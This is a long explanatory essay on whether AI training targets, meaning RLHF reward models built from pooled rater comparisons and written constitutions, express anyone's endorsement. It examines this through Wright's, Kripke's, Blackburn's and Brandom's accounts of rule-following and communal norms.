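# Collective human preferences as training targets: whose endorsement do they express?

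## How many people's judgments become one training target

AI developers train language models on people's judgments of which answers are better. They use the judgments to compute a single score for each possible answer, then train the model to produce answers that score well. Researchers and companies often say the resulting model follows "human preferences" or "human values", which suggests that some group of people, perhaps all of humanity, holds those preferences. But the computation produces one result even if the people who made the judgments disagree, don't know of one another or wouldn't accept the outcome. Determining whose view the result expresses, if anyone's, therefore involves questions about groups and norms as well as machine learning.

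A *training target* is whatever developers optimise a model to produce or satisfy, such as a learned score or a written list of principles. A *rater* is a person whose judgments of model outputs are used in training. The *aggregate* is the single result that a procedure computes from many people's judgments. Calling it an aggregate does not assume that any group holds it. To *endorse* something is to take it to be correct or acceptable, in a way that others can ask you to answer for.

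### From comparisons to a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described it for a single human overseer, who compares short stretches of an agent's behaviour. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, a model trained to continue passages of internet text. They hired about 40 contractors as raters and worked in three stages.

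1. The raters wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the raters ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs (nine answers give 36 pairs) and trained a reward model on them, which is a function that gives every answer a single score.
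3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the version that came out of the first stage. No rater takes part here, because the reward model stands in for them.

Such comparisons are still the typical data for reward models, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

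What connects the comparisons to the scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. For two answers y and y' to the same prompt, with scores r(y) and r(y'), it gives the probability that a rater prefers y:

P(y preferred to y') = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(y) - r(y'))))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that y wins 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95 percent.

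The scores start out more or less arbitrary, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly they fit the data. For each comparison, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's choice. A probability of 73 percent gives a loss of 0.31, and a probability of 27 percent gives a loss of 1.31. Training reduces the total loss by raising the score of the answer the rater chose and lowering the score of the other. The adjustment is larger when the current scores assign the rater's choice a lower probability.

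### One unsure rater or a hundred settled ones

Suppose the data contain 100 comparisons of the same two answers, A and B, and people prefer A in 73 of them. Those 73 comparisons push A's score up relative to B's, and the other 27 push it down. The pushes balance when A's score is almost exactly 1 higher than B's, which is where the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time.

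These data could come from a single rater who sees the pair 100 times, finds the choice close, leans toward A, and picks it 73 times. They could also come from 100 raters who each see the pair once and all have firm views: 73 think A is clearly better and 27 think B is clearly better. With the raters' names removed, the 100 records are the same in both cases, and so is the fitted gap.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the training data. They write u(a, z) for the value of answer a when the hidden context is z. This can describe one unsure rater, if z is random variation in that person's estimates, or a divided population, if z is the identity of the person judging. The training procedure receives only the share of comparisons that each answer wins, averaged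 over z, and that share is 73 percent in both cases.

Real data contain even less to go on. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT project, as OpenAI called its trained models, came from one rater each, because Ouyang and colleagues wanted to save money. A split like 73 to 27 would therefore show up only across many similar prompts. (Their paper also reports a figure of about 73 percent, but that is how often two raters agreed with each other. If every pair of answers split the raters 73 to 27, two raters drawn at random would agree only about 61 percent of the time.)

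A model that favours A matches the unsure rater's own leaning but goes against the 27 settled raters who prefer B, and reinforcement learning can make this much worse. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(β × gap), where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. If a model at first gives the two answers equally often and the gap is 1, it ends up giving A 73 percent of the time when β is 1. When β is 5, the odds are 148 to 1, so the model almost never gives the answer that more than a quarter of the raters preferred.

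Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less often. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

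### Disagreement as noise

When raters disagree, the usual interpretation is that they share one standard and sometimes misapply it. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the usual set-up as one human with one reward function, plus random error, and object that it treats differences between raters as noise. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) likewise find that RLHF methods assume a "ground-truth" reward that people's preferences reflect with some noise.

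The assumption is often reasonable. Raters get tired, rush and misread, and whether a summary contains an invented fact does not depend on who is reading it. Ouyang and colleagues also found considerable similarity among their raters' preferences. They divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the raters they had been trained on. All these raters had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence about other people's preferences.

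Other evidence suggests that some of the disagreement is not error. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates from three projects, ranging from 63 to 77 percent. Such rates could reflect a lot of both carelessness and sincere differences of opinion, but they don't show how much each contributes.

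More elaborate statistics do not necessarily help. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes variants of Bradley-Terry that give each rater a precision γ, which multiplies the gap between the scores. Under the model, a rater with a γ near zero chooses almost at random and has little influence on the result. But these variants still use one scale of scores for everybody, so a rater who consistently holds a minority view fits it badly and appears unreliable. *NUTMEG* (2025), a statistical model for labelled data, estimates a correct label for each subpopulation instead of assuming a single one for everybody. This requires data on which subpopulation each rater belongs to, which anonymous pooling discards.

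A recent method for AI judges goes further and discards contested cases. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two AI models rate each answer against a written rubric. If their ratings differ by more than a set threshold, the answer receives the average reward of its group, which cancels its effect on training. This is a sensible precaution against unreliable AI judges, but the same rule applied to people would remove from the target the questions on which they differ most.

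### Written constitutions and specifications

Developers also train models to follow written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model does most of the judging. Conitzer and colleagues describe two uses of the list. In the first, the model drafts an answer and revises it several times, each time to fit a different principle, and developers train it on the final drafts. In the second, a feedback model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two answers marked A and B. The probabilities it assigns to the two letters replace human raters' choices as training data for a reward model.

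Anthropic released a new and much longer constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026 (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026). The company treats it as the final authority on how the models should behave, and uses the models to produce training data from it, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic wrote the document itself and sought comments from outside experts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a comparable document as a target to train toward. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of it, and a group from several departments approves the final wording.

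A document of this kind moves the problem of pooling many people's judgments "one level up", as Halpern and colleagues put it, rather than removing it. People's differing views about principles still have to be combined into one text, and someone must use discretion where the principles conflict. Suppose 73 of 100 people want an assistant to help with a risky but legal hobby without comment, and 27 want it to give a warning first. If a drafter writes the majority's rule into the constitution, the text favors the majority's view just as the reward model's score did. OpenAI acknowledges that on many such matters there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree".

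A constitution can express endorsement more clearly than a reward score, because it has known authors who can give reasons for what they wrote. Anthropic presents its constitution as the company's own vision. Endorsement is harder to establish when a developer offers a text as the public's view. OpenAI ran pilot studies on an earlier version of the Model Spec with around 1,000 people, but said that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

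### Attitude, decision or statistic

Go back to the 100 settled raters. People could mean at least three things by saying that "the raters prefer A".

- **A statistic about a population.** Of the 100 raters, 73 judged A better. This can be true of any 100 people, including people who have never heard of each other. It is false if someone has miscounted, and misleading if someone extends it to a population that the 100 do not resemble.
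- **A collective decision.** The 100 put the matter to a vote and A won. A vote needs a rule, and voters who know what they are settling. The 27 can go on thinking B better and still accept that A won. They can also complain that the rule was unfair or that nobody had the authority to impose it, even if the count was accurate.
- **A group's attitude.** The 100, as a body, hold that A is better. People say this sort of thing about juries, boards and governments. Outsiders can ask such a body for its reasons and hold it to what it said before.

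A reward model's output is at least a statistic. Halpern and colleagues define the quantity it estimates as the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers one answer to another. They add that where raters really disagree, fitting the scores also determines how much one side's judgments count against the other's. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the procedure matches a known voting rule, the Borda count. The process therefore involves a decision, but it is hard to see it as the raters' decision. OpenAI's contractors were doing a paid job under instructions that the researchers wrote, and nothing in the published account suggests that they thought they were voting on how a model should treat everyone else. It seems more accurate to say that the developer decided, using the raters' judgments as evidence.

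The case for an attitude is weaker still, because no stage of the pipeline requires the raters to form a common view or take responsibility for one. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) write that RLHF presumes, without stating it, that one model can represent many users' preferences. They note that economists disagree about whether preferences can be aggregated at all, and they describe reward models as optimisation targets rather than accurate representations of human values. Ouyang and colleagues likewise wrote that their method aligned GPT-3 with a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

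Training data alone cannot establish that a model follows what humanity prefers. The people whose answers were combined may not form a group at all. If they do, the group may not hold the view that the aggregate assigns to it, and a view that most members hold separately might not be the group's. Someone also has to say whether the group consists of the raters, the users, or everyone the model affects. Even if all its members agree, the group may be wrong. If all 100 raters prefer an answer that contains a false date, the date is still false. But for the proper use of a word, or what counts as rude, it is much less clear what could make an answer right other than the agreement of the people concerned.

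## Wright's view: the community's agreement sets the standard

The best-known argument that a group's agreement can make an answer right grew out of a puzzle about rules in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A speaker who understands a word can use it correctly or incorrectly, so she seems to follow a rule for its use, and the rule has to cover cases she has never met. A child who has learned to add will one day meet two numbers she has never added, and one answer will already be the right one. Wittgenstein asked what could have made it right.

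### Seeming right and being right

Wittgenstein imagined someone who keeps a diary and writes "S" whenever a certain sensation comes back. Nobody else can tell when it occurs, so the diarist can check an entry only against his own impression that this is the same sensation as before. If that impression is the only test, whatever seems right to him is right, and Wittgenstein concluded that "here we can't talk about 'right'".

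The problem also arises for public words and sums. Wittgenstein described a pupil who has learned to keep adding 2, reaches 1000, and continues 1004, 1008, 1012. He insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that" just as well as it fits "add 2". His teacher can explain again, but the pupil may interpret the explanation in an unexpected way too. If the pupil's own understanding settles how the series goes on, then he made no mistake in writing 1004.

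McManus (1995), in *The Epistemology of Self-Knowledge and the Presuppositions of Rule-Following*, sets out how some philosophers argue from here to the need for a community. Observers learn which rule a person is following from how he applies it. To find his mistakes, they would have to compare his behaviour with the rule. But if his behaviour fixes the rule, they are comparing that behaviour with itself, and it always matches. Norman Malcolm concluded in 1989 that a sign must have a use independent of what any one speaker does with it, and that only a community with a customary use can provide this. The book chapter *Normativity and Community* defends the general claim, called the "community thesis", that norms and standards of correctness can exist only within communities.

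Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker objected that someone alone on an island can still correct himself, by shaking his head, stamping his foot and starting again. H. O. Mounce replied that this shows only what the person takes to be an error. A child learning arithmetic can be wrong even if he has thought it through as fully as he can and still feels compelled to go on as he does, because his teachers are training him in a practice that exists independently of him.

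McManus thinks the argument fails. Observers interpret a person's rules, beliefs and circumstances together, so they can reasonably judge that a solitary person has made a mistake he never notices. And if someone with good eyesight and memory still gives odd answers after every chance to reflect, they would naturally conclude that he is following a different rule, or none. This is a good reason to doubt the claim that a solitary person cannot follow rules, but it doesn't explain what makes an answer correct when many people share a practice, which is the case that matters for pooled judgments.

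### The community as the last authority

In *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980), the British philosopher Crispin Wright questioned an assumption he called investigation-independence. Wright (2012) explains in *Replies Part I* that this is the idea that a statement's meaning and the facts can together settle whether it is true, with no contribution from how people tend to judge.

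Wright had come to the problem through mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. People gave "prime" and "sum" their meanings through a finite amount of teaching and calculating. Wright found it hard to see how anything they did could have fixed whether the conjecture holds for an even number too long for anyone to write down. Most people would still say that such a number either is or isn't the sum of two primes, even if nobody will ever find out which.

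A judgment is *ratification-independent* if it is correct or incorrect whatever the community says about it, now or later. Wright argues against such judgments roughly as follows.

1. A speaker's own impression cannot be the standard for her use of a word, because then she could never be wrong.
2. Other speakers provide something for her to be wrong about. If she calls a shade green and everyone else calls it blue, her use is out of line whether or not she notices.
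3. Someone may ask whether the others are right. A standard for them would have to be a pattern that the word's meaning has already laid down for every case, independently of anybody's reactions.
4. The community has no way to consult such a pattern except by making more judgments. If its members check again and still agree, they have produced another verdict of the same kind. They are in the same position as the diarist.
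5. So the community is an authority over each speaker, and there is no further authority over the community. Its agreed verdict has no standard to meet. For a speaker, being correct consists in being in line with that verdict.

This account is attractive because it appeals only to people and what they do to explain how a person can be wrong. It also fits some words very well. For example, it would be odd to suggest that all English speakers, after discussing the matter, are wrong about what counts as brunch.

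Wright wrote of "securable" assent, which is agreement that the community could reach using its usual ways of checking. A majority that answers in a hurry can therefore be wrong if the community would answer differently after looking into the question. But the account rules out a mistake that the whole community would still make after all its checks, and John McDowell and Robert Brandom later attacked it on that point.

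### Kripke's community

The American philosopher Saul Kripke published a different communal account in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, without endorsing it.

Kripke imagined a sceptic who questions a person adding 57 and 68 for the first time. The person answers 125 and believes he is using "plus" as he always has. The sceptic suggests that the person used to mean something else by "plus". In a simplified version, the old rule gave the ordinary sum for every pair of numbers except 57 and 68, for which it gave 5. The person's past calculations don't rule this out, because he had never added that pair. Remembering what he told himself about adding doesn't help either, because he might have meant something unusual by those words too. The sceptic concludes that no fact about the person makes it true that he meant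 addition.

In Kripke's solution, the community decides when to treat someone as meaning addition by "plus". If a person's answers agree with other people's often enough, the community accepts him as competent and relies on his sums. Agreement plays a smaller role here than in Wright's account. It entitles people to say that a speaker means addition, but it doesn't make 125 the right answer to 68 + 57. Kripke explicitly warned against the theory that the correct sum is, by definition, whatever nearly everybody would give.

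The two accounts also start from different questions, which Dodd (2023) distinguishes in *'Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity'*. Kripke's, the relevance question, is what determines that someone is following one rule and not another that fits everything he has done so far. Wright's, the constitutive question, is what determines what a rule requires in a new case, once it is clear which rule someone is following. A community could help answer either question without helping to answer the other. But *Replies Part I* finds the same difficulty in both books, that of explaining how anything people do could give their words one definite meaning.

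### Blackburn's objection

Simon Blackburn (1984) argues in *The Individual Strikes Back* that communities are no better off than individuals against the sceptic. All the sums a community has ever done, like an individual's, are a finite sample. They fit ordinary addition, but they also fit any number of bent rules that depart from it in cases nobody has reached. He imagines a community whose members have each understood their training differently and have agreed so far by luck. To its members, it would look just like a community with a single practice. So if the sceptic defeats an individual because he cannot show that he has kept to one rule, the sceptic should also defeat a community because its members cannot show that they share one.

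Blackburn compares the members of a community to the successive moments of one person's life. The sceptic asks what makes a person today faithful to the rule he followed yesterday, and can also ask what makes one person faithful to the same rule as her neighbour. If the members of the community answer that they simply see each other as following the same rule, a solitary person can answer that he sees his past and present selves as following the same rule.

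As Blackburn reports it, Kripke concedes that the community cannot find the missing fact either, but says that it does have standards for accepting someone as a competent user of "plus". Blackburn objects that this does not explain what the community is accepting that person *as*. He uses Michael Dummett's example of a castaway, alone since birth, who finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it on demand. Kripke allows that we can describe the castaway as following rules, but holds that in doing so we take him into our community. Blackburn replies that we also use our own concepts when we say that an uninhabited island has a tree on it, but the tree would be there whatever we thought.

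Wright's 1980 account allows a better reply to the sceptic, which is that no rule already in force binds the community. The sceptic assumes that there is such a rule and asks how the community can tell that it has kept to it. On Wright's account, if the members of the lucky community one day disagree about a sum and no amount of checking brings them to agree, they have no shared standard for that sum. If they never disagree, the hidden differences between them have no effect on what is correct. The community can do without the distinction between seeming right and being right that an individual needs.

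Blackburn sees that this would silence the sceptic, but he rejects it and uses the example of an orchestra to explain why. Suppose the orchestra has no score and there is no correct way for any single instrument to play, but there are standards of harmony between instruments. If most of the players are playing notes from a C major chord, someone who plays a dissonant note is wrong by the orchestra's standard. Blackburn argues that judgment is different, because if everyone else suddenly said that 57 plus 68 is 5, a person who went on saying 125 would not become wrong.

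A defender could answer that people who all said 5 would have changed what they mean by "plus", so they wouldn't be contradicting him. That answer handles bizarre cases like this one, but not an ordinary false belief that a whole community shares while its words keep their meanings. Blackburn's sceptical argument therefore does less damage to Wright than to Kripke, but the reply to it commits Wright to a consequence that is very hard to accept about sums or daffodils.

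### Wright's later views

Wright later moved away from the 1980 account, and *Rule-Following without Reasons* (Wright 2007) treats it as one side of a dilemma. Communitarians hold that a judgment is correct if it matches other people's impressions of what the rule requires. This threatens to reduce correctness to "a kind of marching in step" and leaves no room for judgments that are true whatever anyone says. Platonists hold that meaning and circumstances settle the right answer by themselves, so a whole community could get it wrong even if its members were clear-headed, attentive and competent. Platonists have to explain what these independent requirements are and how people know them.

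In a 1989 paper on Noam Chomsky's linguistics, Wright looked for a position between the two. He asked which comes first, the facts or people's best judgments about them. Good conditions might simply help people detect facts that are there anyway. Alternatively, the facts might be what they are *because* people would judge them so under good conditions. Facts of this latter kind are *judgment-dependent*. Wright tested for them with statements of the following form:

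If conditions C hold for a person S, then P is true if and only if S judges that P.

For "this tomato is red", C might include daylight, normal eyesight and attention. Almost anything passes the test if C can be any conditions at all, so Wright added restrictions, which he set out at length in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992):

- The statement must be knowable from an understanding of the concepts, without an experiment.
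- C must say something substantial. "Whatever it takes to get the answer right" would make the statement true of any subject whatever.
- C must not already take for granted the facts that the judgments are supposed to determine.
- There must be no better explanation of why judgments made under C are true, such as that C helps people detect something independent of them.

On this approach, everyone can be wrong at once if no one is in the right conditions. A village looking at a white plate under red light may all agree that it is pink, but the plate is still white. The standard is now the opinion people would form under conditions C, rather than whatever they actually agree on, and someone has to specify C.

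Wright applied the approach to the meaning and grammar of newly heard sentences, but not to every rule. He suggested that their meaning and grammar depend on how competent speakers would take them under appropriate conditions. The approach works best where a person can separate a judgment about the rule from a judgment about the situation. Wright illustrates this with castling in chess, which is allowed only if, among other things, the king and the rook have not yet moved. Someone who has never heard of castling can still check whether they have moved. The rule for "red" doesn't allow this separation, because the only description of the situations in which it applies is that the thing is red, and a person must already have the concept to recognise them.

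By 2007 Wright thought that cases like "red" cast doubt on the constitutive question, at least as he read Wittgenstein. A speaker who calls a tomato red doesn't consult a rule and work out what it requires. Wittgenstein wrote that she follows the rule "blindly", which Wright takes to mean that no earlier judgment gives her a reason for her response. Her knowledge of the rule is simply her ability to use the word. If so, there are no separate facts about the rule's requirements for her to track, and it is a mistake to ask whether the community or something beyond it constitutes them.

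Agreement still matters on this reading, because people who did not tend to agree in their judgments would have no rules. But agreement does not decide particular cases. Wright points out that people sometimes say a consensus rests on ignorance or a mistake, and that Wittgenstein wanted to leave that practice as it is.

Wright calls this position quietism and admits that it is counterintuitive. Dodd also denies that anything outside a rule has to fix what it requires. Wright had discussed a similar answer, which compares asking what settles a rule's requirements to asking what settles the shape of a triangle. He replied that anyone can make a triangle by drawing it, but it is puzzling how anyone could make something that contains instructions for endless situations they never thought of. In *Replies Part I*, he still regarded parts of the problem as open, writing that either basic competence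 in a language is not rule-following or philosophers need a different model of rule-following.

### If the 1980 account applied to a training target

Wright was not writing about AI, so the following is an inference from his 1980 account. Suppose developers train a model to judge rudeness by what English speakers would agree to call rude. If that agreement is what makes something rude, a training target that matches it could not be wrong about rudeness. The developers could still fail to capture the agreement by asking the wrong people, recording the answers badly or fitting a poor reward model.

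This result would be convenient for a company that says its model follows human values, but it would cover much less than the company might hope, because Wright's account is about agreement and most disputed training data contain only a majority. If discussion would not bring the 73 settled raters and the other 27 to agree, the community has no agreed verdict, and Wright's argument does not imply that the 27 are wrong.

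On Wright's account, a group of raters can also be wrong even when they agree. They are only a few members of the community, and a quick comparison between two answers is not the verdict the community would reach after checking.

A finite set of comparisons fits many scoring functions that differ on prompts no rater has seen, much as a finite set of sums fits many rules for "plus". Training selects one of these functions. On the 1980 account, the standard for a new prompt would be what the community would agree on if asked, and the reward model's score would be a prediction of that agreement.

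Judgment-dependence would support a weaker inference. An aggregate could be mistaken whenever the raters judged under poor conditions, such as when they were rushed or did not know the subject. Developers would have to specify good conditions without building in the answers they want. "Raters judge well when they choose the more helpful answer" would fail Wright's restrictions if the judgments are supposed to determine helpfulness. "Raters have time to read both answers and no stake in the result" is more promising, though probably not enough by itself to guarantee a correct verdict.

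### What humankind would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on AI risk, took the idea of better conditions much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should predict what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where those predicted wishes agree.

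Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would get him what he wants but override his decision, which he made only because he lacked one fact. Coherent extrapolated volition also allows for changes in people's characters and in how they have influenced each other, so the result may be much further from anything they now say they want.

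The proposal resembles judgment-dependence in making idealised opinion the standard, but its conditions are different. People can look at a tomato in daylight and report its colour, but nobody has ever met Yudkowsky's conditions, so no one could compare the AI's prediction with a real verdict. One of the conditions also depends on people's present ideals, so a man who wishes he were more forgiving would be extrapolated in a different direction from one who wishes he were more ruthless. The proposal is also about what an AI should do, so someone could accept it as the best available target without believing that extrapolated agreement *makes* anything right.

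Yudkowsky takes "we" to mean humankind, not the AI's programmers or its users. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether this includes people with severe dementia, the dead, future generations or other animals. Settling this by agreement would be circular, because it would require first knowing whose agreement counts. Yudkowsky allows the extrapolated wishes to change the procedure later, but those wishes would still come from whichever group the developers included at the start.

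Even if it is settled who the members are, the people who agree are imagined versions of them. A living person may reject what her better-informed self would supposedly want. In that case she hasn't endorsed it, and it would be strange to hold her responsible for it. If the imagined versions disagree, the procedure doesn't produce a shared wish. The community in Wright's 1980 account at least consists of living speakers who can correct each other, although Brandom objects that particular speakers always do the correcting and that a community doesn't assess anything.

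## Brandom's objection: individuals assess, communities do not

The philosopher Robert Brandom made this objection in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), a book about how people give words their meaning by using them. He agreed with Wright that a use of a word can be correct or incorrect only if people treat one another's uses as correct or incorrect. Wright thought the community does this, but Brandom argued that most communities cannot.

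A *normative attitude* is treating something as correct or incorrect, and a *normative status* is whether it is in fact correct or incorrect. A referee who awards a penalty treats a player's action as a foul, but a replay may show that it wasn't one. In these terms, Wright's 1980 account explains the status of a speaker's judgment by her community's attitude. Brandom asked what it would mean for a community to have an attitude.

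He had already rejected two simpler explanations of correctness. He denied that a use is correct if it follows a stated rule, because people can apply a rule well or badly, so they would need another rule for applying it, and so on without end. He also denied that a use is correct if it fits the regular pattern of past use, because any behaviour fits some pattern. The pupil who continued Wittgenstein's series with 1004 was following a pattern of his own. An appeal to the community looks more promising, because other people don't just behave differently from the pupil but also correct him. The theorist then has to say which of their corrections amount to a verdict by the community.

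### How many people make a verdict

Assenting, endorsing and accepting are primarily things that individuals do. A teacher crosses out a pupil's answer of 1004, for example, or an editor changes "infer" to "imply". Brandom objected that saying "the community" rejected the pupil's answer personifies the community, treating it as a single person who considered the answer and rejected it.

Brandom made an exception for communities that hold meetings or have authorised representatives. A club can vote to expel a member, and an ambassador can accept terms for a government. English speakers never meet as a group, and nobody has the authority to accept a new word on their behalf. Meetings also couldn't be the original source of norms, because a meeting already needs norms about who may vote and what counts as a vote.

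A defender of Wright can reply that "the community accepts this" is shorthand for many individual acceptances, much as "the British drink a lot of tea" is shorthand for what many people drink. Brandom then asked how many acceptances it takes. Requiring unanimity is too strict, because any large group will include someone who is confused, stubborn or joking, and a single dissenter would leave the community with no view. Any lower threshold needs a justification. If 60 percent of speakers accept a use of a word, two theorists can agree about everything that anyone has said or done and still disagree about whether the community accepts it, because one sets the threshold at half and the other at two-thirds.

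Wright's notion of securable assent, the agreement people would reach after checking, helps a little because it excludes answers given as jokes or in a hurry. But people can check well or badly, so the theorist needs to say what counts as checking properly. Answering "whatever the community accepts as proper checking" raises the same question about that acceptance.

Another possible reply is that the threshold is vague. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, yet there are heaps. This seems right where nearly everyone agrees, as with "brunch". It helps less where speakers are divided, as they are over whether "literally" can mean "very much". The account was supposed to settle who is mistaken in such cases, and a vague threshold leaves that undecided.

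### Experts and members

A theorist might instead give some people's approval more weight. Most people can't tell gold from iron pyrite by looking. If they all called a lump of pyrite gold, a jeweller who disagreed would be right. So perhaps the community accepts a use of a word when experts on the subject accept it.

Brandom answered that being an expert is already a normative status. An expert is someone whose judgment other people *ought* to respect, and people often respect the wrong ones. Royal courts, for example, have taken advice from astrologers. An observer who recorded only who deferred to whom would classify the astrologer and the jeweller alike. Defining experts as the people whom the community accepts as experts would be circular, because the theorist is already using experts to explain communal acceptance.

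Deciding who belongs to the community raises the same problem. The French word *chair* means flesh. A French speaker who calls a piece of meat *chair* makes no mistake in English, because she isn't speaking English, but a child learning English who calls it "chair" does. The difference is that only the child ought to conform to English usage. For Brandom, the members of a community are the people who ought to conform to its norms, so membership is a normative status too.

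If members are instead defined by their behaviour, as the people who mostly talk alike, then anyone who differs enough stops being a member. A theorist can then produce as much agreement as he likes by leaving out the people who disagree. He also can no longer say that a member is persistently wrong, which was the reason for bringing in the community.

Brandom concluded that nobody can infer a community's attitudes from regularities of behaviour alone. An observer with a complete record of everything people said and every reaction to it would still have to decide how many reactions are enough, whose reactions count for more, and whom the norms bind before reporting what the community accepts. Brandom remarked that these difficulties can be overcome, but a theorist can do so only by relying on claims about what people ought to do.

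How serious this objection is for Wright depends on what he wanted to explain. If he meant communal assent to show how norms arise from non-normative facts about behaviour, the objection is serious, because his explanation relies on two normative terms, "expert" and "member". Someone who never hoped to do without norms can accept this and still hold that communal agreement settles what counts as rude, but can't also hold that it settles who the experts and members are.

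Brandom's theory has a similar circle in it. He explains normative statuses by people's attitudes, and then describes the attitudes in normative terms. Fossen, in *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism*, reports that many commentators have complained about this. *Making It Explicit* treats social practice as normative from the start and doesn't promise to explain norms away, but it may disappoint readers who wanted to know where norms come from. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls the book's first chapter, where the argument about communities appears, one of its most unsatisfactory sections. Fossen suggests giving up the idea that attitudes create statuses once and for all. On this view, statuses come into play when people hold each other to account, and they stay open to dispute.

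### Keeping score

Brandom replaced the community's verdict with *deontic scorekeeping*, in which each individual keeps track of the commitments and entitlements of everyone she deals with, herself included. A commitment is something a person has made herself responsible for, such as a claim she has to defend. An entitlement is something she has the authority to say or do.

Suppose Ana picks some mushrooms and says that they are chanterelles. Ben takes her to be committed to that claim. He believes that chanterelles are edible, so he also takes her to be committed to these mushrooms being edible, even if she hasn't thought about eating them. Ana has picked mushrooms for years and Ben knows of no reason to doubt the claim, so he treats her as entitled to it and then accepts it himself.

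Ben now treats Ana as knowing that the mushrooms are chanterelles. In *Brandom's Challenges*, Wanderer matches the three parts of Ben's attitude to the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Ben attributes the commitment to Ana, which corresponds to belief. He also attributes the entitlement to her, which corresponds to justification, and takes on the same commitment himself, which corresponds to truth.

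Ben can then tell Dev that the mushrooms are chanterelles. If Dev asks how he knows, Ben can send him to Ana, who took responsibility for defending the claim when she made it. But Carla saw the mushrooms growing out of a stump, and chanterelles grow from soil. When Carla points this out, Ana has to give a reason, refer Carla to whoever told her, or dispute the challenge. If Ben thinks the challenge is good, he stops treating Ana as entitled to her claim until she answers it. He also stops treating Dev as entitled to repeat it on her word.

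By the end of the morning, Ben, Carla and Dev may have three different records of what Ana is committed to and entitled to say. As Fossen puts it, there is no "sovereign perspective", only the perspectives of the people taking part. Each of them can still distinguish between the commitments Ana acknowledges and those they think she has actually undertaken, and Brandom bases his account of objectivity on that distinction.

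Brandom calls the relation between two individuals who assess each other an *I-thou* relation, and an individual's relation to a community as a whole an *I-we* relation. He thinks that people form a "we" by first holding one another to commitments, so philosophers who start with I-we relations have the order backwards.

For example, Jürgen Habermas suggested that bank employees ought to wear neckties because members of a bourgeois culture associate certain dress codes with handling money reliably. Brandom replied in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts* that such values are commitments of the participants. The employees may have taken on some by accepting their jobs, and the customers may have others. Whether these commitments exist is a matter of fact, but the fact depends on what people do. "Society expects bankers to wear ties" can therefore describe the commitments of individual people,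 without assuming that society itself expects anything.

### A dispute about "thou"

Habermas doubted that scorekeeping involves a "thou". In a courtroom, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer speak to each other and expect replies, while the jurors listen and decide who is winning. Habermas objected that Brandom's scorekeepers are all like the jurors, because they assess what a speaker says as observers and none of them has to answer her.

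Brandom called this "on the whole a fair characterization" and defended starting from the observer. Habermas thought that the point of speaking is to reach a shared understanding. Brandom denied that language as a whole has a point, or that people need a full shared understanding to do things together. He compared people in conversation to ballroom dancers, who make different movements at every moment and share a dance by coordinating them. He also wanted to explain what an assertion is without assuming that speakers already have intentions and expectations, because he thought that only creatures who can make assertions have those. He therefore accepted the surprising consequence that people could make claims and draw inferences even if none of them ever spoke expecting an answer.

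Wanderer found a gap in this position by examining challenges. Brandom's model needs them, because a promise to defend a claim if someone challenges it means nothing if nobody can challenge it. Yet in the one example that *Making It Explicit* works through, a scorekeeper A treats C as having challenged B and so stops attributing entitlement to B. B and C need never have heard of each other. In the mushroom case, Carla could have made her remark to Ben after Ana had gone home, and Ben's record would have changed in the same way.

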